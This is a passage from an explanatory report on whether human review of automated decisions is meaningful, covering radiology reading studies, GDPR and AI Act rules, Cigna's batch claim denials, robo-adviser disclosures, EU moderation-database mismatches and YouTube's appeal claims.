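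The planted cases have to resemble the ones the hospital worries about. A cancer that the software has clearly marked doesn't test over-reliance, so some should be cancers that the software scored low. The hospital also has to keep reports on planted cases out of real patients' records. Evans and colleagues had to invent names and histories for their cases, which they describe as challenging. Moderation services would find planting cases easier because they could reuse old posts for which specialists have already agreed on the correct decision.

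Making reviewers more alert is a different aim, and would take many more planted cases. Evans's radiologists missed 30% of cancers at a prevalence of about 1%, so raising prevalence to that level isn't enough. Raising it to 5.4% among the 90,000 low-scored scans would require about 5,000 planted cancers. In laboratory experiments, a burst of displays with many targets can reduce the prevalence effect in the search that follows. This approach would need far fewer planted cases, but Evans and colleagues leave open whether anything similar would work in a clinic.

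Airports already add simulated weapons to the baggage images that screeners see, but this has not guaranteed good detection. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover test in which screeners missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives.

### Caps on session length

CO-OPS gives little reason to force breast screening readers to take a break every half hour. Readers recalled more women just after a break, without finding significantly more cancers. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the recall rates at the start of a session and at the 200th woman would be 28,400 recalls a year. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers choose when to take breaks in sessions of up to 200 women.

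Harder tasks may need shorter sessions. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a training study of a fast form of breast MRI, found that accuracy tended to worsen when readers examined more than 50 scans in a batch. Each scan contains more images than a mammogram. For mammograms, the paper cites a suggested limit of 60 to 70 women per batch, based on the Norwegian data. That limit may be more sensible where only one reader checks each mammogram, because no colleague will catch cancers missed late in a batch.

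The case for limiting the length of a whole shift is stronger, because major discrepancies among trainees doubled after ten hours. But any cap that reduces the hours people work also reduces review capacity.

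## What makes human involvement meaningful

Human involvement is meaningful when a person has the authority, information and time to change the outcome, and judges the case for herself. Without that authority, even a well-rested reviewer who notices every mistake can't correct them.

Having a person somewhere in the process isn't enough. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment software by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, discusses specialists who help configure a scoring tool. They do this long before anyone applies, so they can't alter what happens to a particular applicant. A signature isn't enough either, because people can sign things they haven't read.

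A formal power to override the model can mean little in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned changes.

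The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. This is stricter than requiring that reviewers have authority and time, because it depends on results. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had the scans, the time and the final say, yet seeing the AI's predictions didn't make their estimates more accurate on average. By the EDPS's definition, their involvement may not have been meaningful. It seems better to ask separately whether reviewers have authority and time, and whether they improve decisions. A service can check the first before it handles any cases, but it needs cases with known answers to check the second.

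### Four conditions

Human involvement is meaningful only if reviewers have **authority**, since without it they can only complain to someone who has it. The Polish example shows why written rules are a poor measure of authority. A service can instead count how often reviewers' decisions took effect when they disagreed with the model. It should also compare the effort of overriding the model with the effort of agreeing. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the model easier than overriding it.

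**Information** is necessary too, because a reviewer who sees only the model's output has nothing to check it against. It is less clear whether she also has to understand how the model works. Many policies call for this, but Green cites studies in which explanations didn't help people use predictions and sometimes made them trust wrong ones. The EDPS describes a similar result among 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, whose accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Examples of the model's past failures are probably more useful, and the EDPS recommends including them in reviewers' training.

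Software logs can show whether a reviewer opened the file. The service can test whether she used it by planting cases in which the file contradicts the model's output and counting how often she notices.

**Time** is necessary, but the amount depends on the task. Radiologists in PRAIM read mammograms tagged as normal in a median of 16 seconds, which would be far too short for a contested benefits claim. A service could set a benchmark by measuring how long reviewers need to reach acceptable accuracy without the model. Time records can show that a review was too short, such as one second for a ten-page file, but they are weaker evidence that a review was proper, because a reviewer may leave a file open without reading it.

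**Independent judgment** means that the reviewer can reach a different answer from the model's when the evidence supports it. She doesn't have to disagree often, and she may use the model's output. Over-reliance on that output can remove independence even when the other three conditions hold. The service can test for over-reliance by recording her answer before she sees the output, or by planting cases in which the output is wrong. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) reports that a 2026 California bill on decisions such as hiring and firing would require reviewers to gather their own evidence about the worker.

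Reviewers also need some independence from their employer. The EDPS cites an experiment on hiring and lending decisions in which 1,400 professionals were no more likely to follow an AI's recommendations when it was designed to be fair than when it wasn't, and tended to put their company's interests first. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used software to claim money back from welfare recipients, staff were supposed to check each debt notice. They had targets for the number of notices, and many sent them out without a proper review.

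### What an override rate can't show

The easiest thing to measure is how often reviewers override the model. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That could mean the system is good or the police rarely question it. The table uses invented numbers and yes-or-no decisions to show how both could produce the same figure.

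| | Good model, careful reviewer | Poor model, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model's errors | 50 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 45 | 30 |
| Correct outputs she overturns | 5 | 20 |
| Overrides | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Errors that remain | 10 | 190 |

Let *e* be the model's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she overturns. Then:

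override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The service can't work out three unknown numbers from one observed number, so it needs a sample of cases whose correct answers it has established separately.

A high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is good. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. The judges also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

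According to Green, European and British regulators warn in their guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Frequent agreement is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the agreement rate would make a bad target. If a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers have to override it 100 times, at least 80 of those overrides will be wrong.

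The override rate is more useful for comparing reviewers who get similar cases. If one overrides 8% of outputs and another 0.1%, at least one of them is probably making a lot of mistakes, and the service should find out which.

### The legal tests

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people's rights over a decision depend partly on whether a human was involved in making it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

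The GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little. European regulators therefore say in their guidance that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and two court rulings from 2023 made adding such a person less useful as a way to avoid the restriction.

The first ruling came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to them. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber claimed that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand after a signal of possible fraud. The court found that Uber hadn't shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". It knew of no case in which the team had contacted a driver after the first warning and based its decision on that conversation. The court therefore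 treated the decisions as solely automated (Turner, 2023).

Uber lost this point because it couldn't produce evidence of a real review. The practical result was a right to information. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the four drivers. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch foundation has since brought a broader claim that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and assigns rides.

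The second ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

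The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't. A company therefore can't escape the rules on automated decisions just because someone else takes the last step. The court didn't specify how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for it to count as a decision, so a score that bank staff often depart from might not qualify.

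Under Article 22A, added to the UK GDPR in 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to the ICO, the person involved must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Applying the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate doesn't count. Employers may still make solely automated decisions, but they must apply the law's safeguards.

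Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Schwemer and Koivisto object that overseers would need almost superhuman abilities to monitor the system, detect problems, interpret its output and decide when to stop it. The requirement was originally due to apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

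### Applicants with low scores

Most of the employers the ICO spoke to thought their recruitment software only supported human decisions, because managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. In the ICO's case study, a tool rates applicants red, amber or green. The manager can read everyone's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

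The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated. The manager has the same authority and files for every applicant, but she is meaningfully involved in only some of the decisions. Involvement therefore has to be judged for each decision, and an average can hide the difference. If she spends five minutes on each of 60 green applicants and five seconds on each of 200 red ones, her average is 73 seconds, which may look like enough time to read a short form properly.

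When hundreds of people apply for a few jobs, reviewing the lowest-scoring applicants may rarely change who gets hired. That is a good argument for automating those rejections, but it doesn't make them human decisions. The ICO lets employers either review every applicant properly or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the required safeguards. The second option is cheaper, and applicants who know that software rejected them know what to contest.

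The employer would still need to read a random sample of the red applications to find out whether the tool is rejecting good people.

### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. Claims that didn't match went to company doctors, who signed off on the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did this without opening patients' files.

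At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. At one minute each, they would have taken 5,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which is about 40 hours of work at the average speed.

One of the patients was a man with bone pain whose doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the patient's medical record and found the test justified. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

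Cigna called the coverage a gross mischaracterisation. It said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures and pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and that medical directors review the ones where the codes don't match. It added that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that a doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim. Cigna (2023) also said the software was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm".

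It matters little here whether PxDx should be called an algorithm, since a doctor can rubber-stamp a simple list as easily as a neural network's output. Cigna's better argument is that matching codes needs no medical judgment. If the list were complete and the codes always right, a doctor who opened the file would add nothing, but Cigna could then have described the denials as automatic. The vitamin D case also suggests that the list missed things a doctor could find in the file.

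Patients sued Cigna, noting that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that a plan with this promise doesn't let an algorithm decide while a medical director only "pushes the button".

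At that stage, the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so the order doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge also dismissed part of the case for three patients because undisputed evidence showed that PxDx hadn't handled their claims. Cigna (2025) denies breaking the law. The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

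### An adviser without control of the portfolio

Vanguard's advisers can't change how the model turns a client's answers into a portfolio, so their involvement in that step isn't meaningful, even if they talk with the client at length. It can be meaningful when they help the client correct an answer or plan an estate. So a human adviser's involvement could be important for one decision and nearly meaningless for another, even within the same conversation.

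### Do review requirements do more harm than good?

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" involvement without defining the term precisely.

He argues first that most evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice, override good advice, and keep over-relying on automation even after training. Second, he argues that a requirement that doesn't work can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. Officials and vendors can also credit the algorithm for successes and blame the person operating it for failures.

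One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because it would have been the same without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

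Some American legislation supports Green's worry about loopholes. Khan describes bills under which a business need not disclose that it used AI if a human does any review of, for instance, a healthcare document, so even a glance would be enough.

Green's first step is too pessimistic for some kinds of work. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected more than 1,000 of the software's alerts and still found 204 cancers among those they accepted. They could examine the same image as the software and were trained in what to look for. Green mentions a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that better design could improve oversight. His evidence justifies demanding proof that reviewers help in a particular setting, but it doesn't show that they never can.

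A duty to review also means that someone can be held to account. If Cigna's plans had promised only that software would check the codes, the patients would have had no broken promise to sue over. They also relied on a Californian law that lets only a licensed physician or other competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. Uber's drivers got access to their data because the law distinguishes a real review from a symbolic one. In both cases, the requirement hadn't secured a proper review, but it gave people a way to challenge the lack of one.

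This works only if the duty falls on the party that controls the system. The patients sued Cigna, which designed the process and tracked how fast its doctors cleared claims. A law that made each doctor personally liable for 60,000 denials a month would punish the person with the least control over the system, which is what Green fears. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a worker a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A California bill, AB 2575, would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm.

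Accountability after the fact also falls short of what Green wants. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval. A duty to review is compatible with his proposal, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. Testing reviewers in advance can't guarantee that an agency will keep giving them enough time once cases pile up. A lawsuit can enforce the duty to review, but it may take years. The Cigna case began in July 2023, and the court scheduled the trial for November 2027.

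## Whether disclosed human involvement matches practice

The patients who sued Cigna had a written promise that a medical director would decide, and ProPublica's figures on how fast the company's doctors worked. Most clients, patients and users have only the service's promise. Disclosed involvement is what a service tells them or its regulator about the part people play, and it can be false in two ways. A service can claim that people do work that a machine does or nobody does, or it can claim that work is automated when people do it out of sight.

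| Mismatch | What would prove it | What only suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed human review that didn't happen | Access logs in which no reviewer opened the case, or staff records with too few hours for the reviews claimed | Very fast replies with identical wording |
| Claimed automation that people carried out | Payroll records, contractors' invoices, or logs of who completed each task | Work that slows down at night or at weekends |

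It is easier for outsiders to prove that a service uses undisclosed workers than to prove that a human review it claims never happened. Any of the undisclosed workers can testify, and one set of invoices may be enough proof. To show that nobody looked at a case, an outsider needs a complete log, which normally only the service has.

Whether a disclosure matches practice also depends on its wording. "Our staff review appeals" is true even if they review only one in ten, whereas a single exception disproves "a person reviews every appeal".

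### What robo-advisers tell clients

In February 2017, SEC staff published guidance on what robo-advisers should disclose. They suggested that a firm explain how much people are involved in overseeing and managing individual accounts. For example, a firm might disclose that its staff oversee the algorithm but may not monitor each client's account. They also suggested that the firm describe when it might override the algorithm, for instance by halting trading in a market crisis.

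This was advice from staff rather than a binding rule. But American law already forbids investment advisers from misleading their clients, so the SEC can act against a firm that promises more human attention than it gives.

In its guidelines on suitability (how firms match investments to clients), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) tells robo-advisers to explain clearly the exact extent of human involvement. Firms should also tell clients whether and how they can ask to deal with a person.

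Neither document requires a firm to give that person any power over the portfolio. Vanguard can truthfully tell clients that an adviser will discuss their plans with them, even though the model controls their portfolios. A more useful disclosure would list the main decisions and who can change each one.

In December 2018, the SEC brought a case against the robo-adviser Wealthfront over a false promise of monitoring. The firm offered tax-loss harvesting, selling investments at a loss to reduce a client's tax bill. American tax law disallows the loss in a wash sale, where the client buys substantially the same investment within 30 days before or after the sale. Wealthfront told clients that it monitored their accounts for trades that could cause wash sales. According to the SEC's order, it failed to do this for more than three years, and wash sales occurred in at least 31% of enrolled accounts.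 Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

The Wealthfront order shows that a firm can promise a check for years without carrying it out, and that clients may not notice. The missing monitoring was part of an automated service, so the order is not evidence that robo-advisers lie about their staff. It was also easier to prove than a missing human review would be, because wash sales show up in trading records, while a careful reviewer's wrong decision can look exactly like one that nobody reviewed.

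In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York and the SEC accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of defrauding investors. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by telling them that Nate's AI could complete purchases on shopping websites without human help, apart from rare exceptions. According to the indictment, the actual automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

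Saniger's alleged victims were the investors, since the shoppers could still receive what they ordered. The claim that the app ran on software mattered to the company's value because an app that needs a contractor for each order costs far more to expand. Robo-advisers are tempted to overstate human involvement instead, because a human adviser helps sell the service.

Hidden human work can also put customers at risk. If a company denies that it uses people, customers can't ask who sees their addresses or whether those workers have the training and time to do the job.

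### A radiologist's signature

Radiology has a clear example of a false claim about human review, and it involved no AI. In 2011 a federal jury convicted Rajashakher Reddy, an Atlanta radiologist whose company read scans for hospitals, of fraud. Assistants who weren't doctors had prepared tens of thousands of reports that went out under his name, though he hadn't reviewed the scans.

The hospitals were paying for a radiologist's judgment but got the assistants' judgment. His signed reports looked the same whether he had studied the scan or never opened it.

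Software that drafts reports could make this kind of fraud cheaper, because a radiologist who signs drafts without looking at the scans doesn't need to pay assistants. Fewer people could also testify against her. But the hospital's image viewer can still record whether she opened each scan, and a record that she didn't proves that her signature was false.

The rules for telling patients about AI in their care vary by state. A Texas law in force since September 2025, Senate Bill 1188, requires health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. California's Assembly Bill 3030 covers messages about a patient's health written by generative AI, such as a letter explaining a scan result. The message must carry a notice and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed health professional has read and reviewed it.

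California's exception is reasonable if the professional checks the letter properly. But it means the patient gets no notice in the cases where a careless review would matter. She can't tell a letter that a doctor corrected from one that a doctor merely approved.

A general notice that AI was used would also leave out how the hospital divided the work. In MASAI, "AI supports our radiologists" would have been true whether one radiologist or two had read a woman's scan. It would also be true at a hospital that kept two readers for everyone. To understand what had changed, a woman would need to know how many radiologists had read her scan and whether the software had affected that number.

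### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Platforms have to disclose far more about individual decisions than robo-advisers or hospitals do. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons. In it, the platform must disclose whether it used automation to find the content or to decide what to do about it (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, *Automated Transparency*, 2024).

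Platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Two fields describe automation:

- **Detection** is either automated or not.
- **The decision** is not automated, partially automated or fully automated.

If software finds a suspicious post and a moderator decides to remove it, the entry should show automated detection and a decision that was not automated. If the software also removes the post by itself, the decision should count as fully automated.

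The middle category, "partially automated", is harder to interpret because it could describe a moderator who studies a post with a model's score in view, or one who approves a hundred removals with a click. The fields don't record how long the moderator looked or whether she could have decided differently, so they can't show whether her involvement was meaningful.

The database's quality also depends on what platforms enter. Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million entries from ten days in November 2023, covering shopping sites, app stores and travel services as well as social media. They found that most fields were optional, required only in some circumstances, or unclear about whether platforms had to fill them in. In their sample, TikTok, Google Shopping, Google Maps and AliExpress marked most or all of their decisions as fully automated, while X, LinkedIn and Booking.com marked none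 as automated.

Such large differences could reflect how the companies work or just how they fill in the form. Comparing the entries with what the same companies report elsewhere could show which.

### Two accounts from the same company

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, made this comparison for eight large social media platforms. They analysed all 353 million entries the platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024, and checked them against the transparency reports that the same law requires. The table shows four of the eight.

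| Platform | Entries in the database | The platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 99% automated detection with a partially automated decision, none fully automated | 93.9% of removals automatic |
| Instagram | 93% automated detection with a partially automated decision, none fully automated | 98.4% of removals automatic |
| TikTok | 95% of removals automatic | 45% of removals automatic |
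| X | No automation in detection or decisions | 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts automated |

The reports and the database cover different periods, overlapping by only a few days for Meta and TikTok, so small differences between the two columns mean little. But a company is unlikely to go from automating most of its actions to automating none within weeks.

#### Meta

Facebook reported that it had automatically removed 46.7 million posts and other items in just over five months, and Instagram reported 75.1 million. Both platforms described software that can detect and remove content by itself, but neither marked any decision in the database as fully automated.

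Trujillo and colleagues note that the figures are consistent if partially and fully automated decisions are counted together. Meta would then have reported roughly the right amount of automation under the wrong label, without necessarily inventing any human decisions.

The label still matters because a user who reads "partially automated" may reasonably think a person helped decide. Trujillo and colleagues suggest Meta may have chosen the label because its staff check the software's accuracy on current posts. They disagree with that choice because nobody takes part when the software removes a particular post.

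The wrong label also hides changes over time. Meta gave much of its reviewers' work to language models in 2026. If it had kept calling all its automated decisions "partially automated", the entries would have looked the same before and after the change.

#### TikTok

TikTok's figures differ in the other direction, with the database showing more than twice as much automation as the company's own report. If the report was right, TikTok labelled many human decisions as automatic. That would be the same kind of mismatch as at Nate, although nothing suggests that TikTok meant to deceive anyone.

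The report may instead have been incomplete. It covered only September 2023, and TikTok acknowledged that it lacked some details. The two sources may also have counted different mixtures of videos and comments. TikTok later said that software made 94.1% of its EU removals in the first half of 2026, which is much closer to the database figure, but its moderation could have changed in the meantime.

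#### X

X's report and its database entries are the hardest to reconcile. The report lists about 56,000 actions on content and 2 million on user accounts over 54 days, and its percentages imply that software carried out roughly 1.5 million of these actions, or 73%. In the database, X marked all 466,400 of its entries as involving no automation.

The number of entries alone doesn't make this impossible. X submitted about 4,700 a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 155 hours, or a day's work for about 20 moderators. Moderators would also need time for posts they decided to leave up, but a large company could afford it.

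Other details make the entries much less believable. X reported acting on every item on the day it appeared. It labelled 99.8% of its entries as being about synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, although its report was mostly about spam and manipulation by accounts. Restrictions on accounts made up 97% of the actions in the report but only 6.6% of the entries.

Many of X's actions therefore seem to be missing from the database, and the rest may be wrongly labelled. This is strong evidence of a mismatch because both versions come from X, so at least one must be wrong or seriously incomplete. A badly configured reporting system could enter the same values every time, so the mismatch doesn't establish an intention to mislead.

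X also had no obvious reason to overstate how much of its moderation humans did. Kaushal and colleagues point out that regulators generally consider some automation desirable given the number of posts, and that a lack of automation could count against X in the Commission's investigation of its moderation.

#### YouTube and LinkedIn

YouTube's entries mostly agree with its public statements. YouTube writes on its content review help page that its software usually flags content for a person to evaluate before the company acts. People made the decision in about two thirds of its entries in the database, and software alone handled 28%.

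Some of those human decisions are puzzling, however. YouTube recorded about 732,000 actions on 5 October 2023, against 113,000 on a typical day. Nearly all the actions that day disabled advertisements, supposedly without automation, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible. On each of three days in mid-December, YouTube recorded more than 1.25 million actions and reported a human decision for most of them. Spending ten seconds on each of 1.25 million items would fill more than 430 eight-hour shifts.

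There may be an innocent explanation. If a reviewer blocks an advertiser who has placed thousands of advertisements, the database could record a separate human decision for each one, even though the reviewer didn't look at them all. Those entries would be correct but would give a misleading impression of how much human review took place.

The timing of LinkedIn's entries is weak independent evidence of human work. The number of entries fell sharply at weekends and over the holidays, as one would expect if people made many of the decisions. But LinkedIn's users also post less when they aren't at work, so automated moderation would produce some of the same drop. A better test would compare the number of posts LinkedIn moderated with the number users uploaded on the same day.

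### The same fields a year later

Some early errors could have come from companies still learning to use a new database. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, tested whether reporting had improved. They studied 1.58 billion entries from the same eight platforms, covering March to October 2024, and compared the last 100 days of that period with the database's first 100.

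X still marked 99% of its entries as fully manual and reported no delay between content appearing and its decision. Tessa and colleagues consider this especially implausible because X said it was mostly acting on synthetic media, which is hard for people to detect in large amounts. Trujillo and colleagues found the same problem in more recent entries in their 2026 study of harmonised reports, so it has lasted for years.

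Other platforms also continued to give vague information. The average share of entries filed under the catch-all reason "scope of platform service" fell only from 42.7% to 41.0%. Four platforms reported acting on some content before it was published. TikTok did this in more than 12,000 entries on one day in May 2024, only about 0.1% of its entries that day, but a simple automatic check could have rejected them.

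The database can be informative when a platform fills it in carefully. On 11 September 2024, LinkedIn recorded an unusual number of removed comments, which were about 45 days old. It labelled them as election misinformation and marked almost all the decisions as manual. Tessa and colleagues could therefore infer that people had probably gone back over material from the period between the European Parliament election and the choice of the Commission's president.

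They found no comparable sign for the other platforms, although several had told the EU that they were taking special measures for the election, such as setting up dedicated teams. The number of decisions and the time they took stayed roughly the same. The teams may still have existed, and may have worked on prevention or reviewed many posts and left them up. The database records only restrictions, so it misses much of the work that people do.

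Tessa and colleagues want clearer standards, automatic checks for implausible values, and regulators who ask for an explanation when a platform's entries contradict its other statements. These steps would catch errors like X's, but a platform could still enter false information that looked plausible.

Catching those errors would require auditing a sample of the disclosures. A regulator could choose 100 entries at random from those a platform had marked as manual and ask for the logs showing who opened each case and when. If 5% of such entries were false, the chance of the sample containing none of them would be less than 1%. The regulator would also have to make sure the platform hadn't created or altered the logs afterwards.

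### YouTube's "manually reviewed" appeals

The database covers the original decision to restrict a post or account, so it can't be used to settle disputes about who reviews appeals. One of the most public began in November 2025, after YouTube closed channels for spam and deceptive practices.

On 8 November, YouTube's support account told a man whose appeal had been waiting since 1 October that "Appeals are manually reviewed so it can take time to get a response," according to the trade site PPC Land. Other creators replied that YouTube had rejected their appeals within two to five minutes. One objected that nobody could check a 45-minute video in three minutes. In December, PPC Land wrote that an animator with 650,000 subscribers had later reported a rejection after five minutes.

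YouTube had already made similar claims. It promises on its help page that if a user appeals a decision about content, "a human will review the appeal", and its transparency report says that appeals over removed videos go to human review. Its page for people who have lost a channel, *Channel or account terminations*, explains how to appeal but doesn't say who decides. That omission matters less after the reply of 8 November, because the man had appealed over his channel.

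### YouTube's answer

YouTube published a longer response on 13 November. Its staff had reviewed hundreds of social media posts and the channels they concerned. According to PPC Land, they upheld the vast majority of the terminations, reversed only a handful, and found no faults in the company's systems. YouTube said it uses both automation and people, and that people handle the cases that need careful judgment.

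This is some evidence that most of the terminations were right, although YouTube was checking its own work. It doesn't show how the company had handled the appeals, because software could correctly reject an appeal that YouTube had promised a person would review.

The response did offer an explanation for some of the quick replies. YouTube reviews only one appeal per termination, and a creator who appeals again gets an automatic email that refers to the first rejection. If some of the creators who complained about speed had already lost an appeal, YouTube had not promised them a second human review.

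That can't explain a fast answer to a first appeal, but the wording of the email could help distinguish the two cases. The automatic message states that YouTube has already denied a previous appeal. It is the standard reply to repeat appeals, so receiving it after a first appeal would be good evidence of a fault.

YouTube hasn't disclosed what share of appeals a person reviews, PPC Land noted. When asked about the roughly 12 million channels it closed in 2025, YouTube repeated that people help review appeals but did not say how many terminations it had reversed, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations*.

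YouTube could probably afford to have people review every appeal. If creators appealed 3% of those terminations, about the share of video removals that users appealed in 2020, YouTube would receive 360,000 appeals a year. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 60,000 hours, or about 35 full-time reviewers. Many more appeals would raise the cost, but YouTube's scale alone is no reason to doubt that people could be reviewing them all.

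### Why a fast rejection isn't proof

A YouTube reviewer can reject an appeal without watching the whole video. In an earlier explanation, YouTube said that reviewers use a timestamp to go straight to the moment that broke a rule, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Answers Questions About Community Guidelines Appeals*. If that moment lasts ten seconds, a reviewer could check it and read the appeal in a minute or two.

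That explanation was about penalties for individual videos, but a reviewer can also judge a spam channel quickly. If someone has uploaded hundreds of nearly identical clips, a list of titles and images may be enough. It is harder to see how a reviewer could decide in two minutes whether an animator with a large channel made the work himself. The reviewer would need to look at several videos and perhaps compare them with others.

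The time from appeal to rejection also includes the wait before a reviewer opens the case. A large team can respond within minutes unless every appeal joins a long queue.

The combination of very fast and very slow answers is therefore more suspicious than the fast ones alone. One man had waited more than five weeks when others reported rejections within minutes. Software might have been rejecting the easy cases and leaving the rest for people. But YouTube could also have sent different kinds of appeals to different teams, one of which had no backlog.

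The complaints don't show how common fast rejections were. A note that users attached to a post by YouTube's creator liaison gave an average decision time of five minutes, but people are more likely to post about an appeal that seems unfair than about one that took three days and received a sensible answer.

A slow answer would not prove that a person had reviewed the case either. An appeal can wait in a queue for a month before software rejects it in a second. To settle the matter, YouTube would have to show which employee opened each appeal, what she could see, and when she made her decision. Publishing the full range of response times for first appeals would also help. If thousands of rejections arrived after exactly the same delay at every hour of the day, software would be the most likely explanation.

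### Reversals after public attention

YouTube later restored some of the channels whose appeals it had rejected. In December 2025 it closed the channel of SplashPlate, a Pokémon YouTuber, after another channel copied one of his videos. Its support staff told him the decision was final. The next day, after the case attracted wide attention, YouTube acknowledged that the channel hadn't broken the rules and restored it.

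Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* describes several other channels that YouTube restored after their owners complained publicly. This suggests social media can work as a second route of appeal, which favours creators with many followers.

The reversals show that some decisions were wrong, but not whether a person or AI made them. When a creator called Enderman lost a channel that YouTube had linked to someone else's, he blamed a decision made solely by AI. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* reports that his video didn't make clear whether a person had evaluated the channel.

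In one case, YouTube's support account told a creator that his channel was back, then told him hours later that the team had "checked this again" and the channel would stay closed. Someone was apparently reviewing cases that had become public, but it is unclear whether anyone had looked properly at the first appeal. A creator without an audience may never get a second check.

### What EU law requires of appeals

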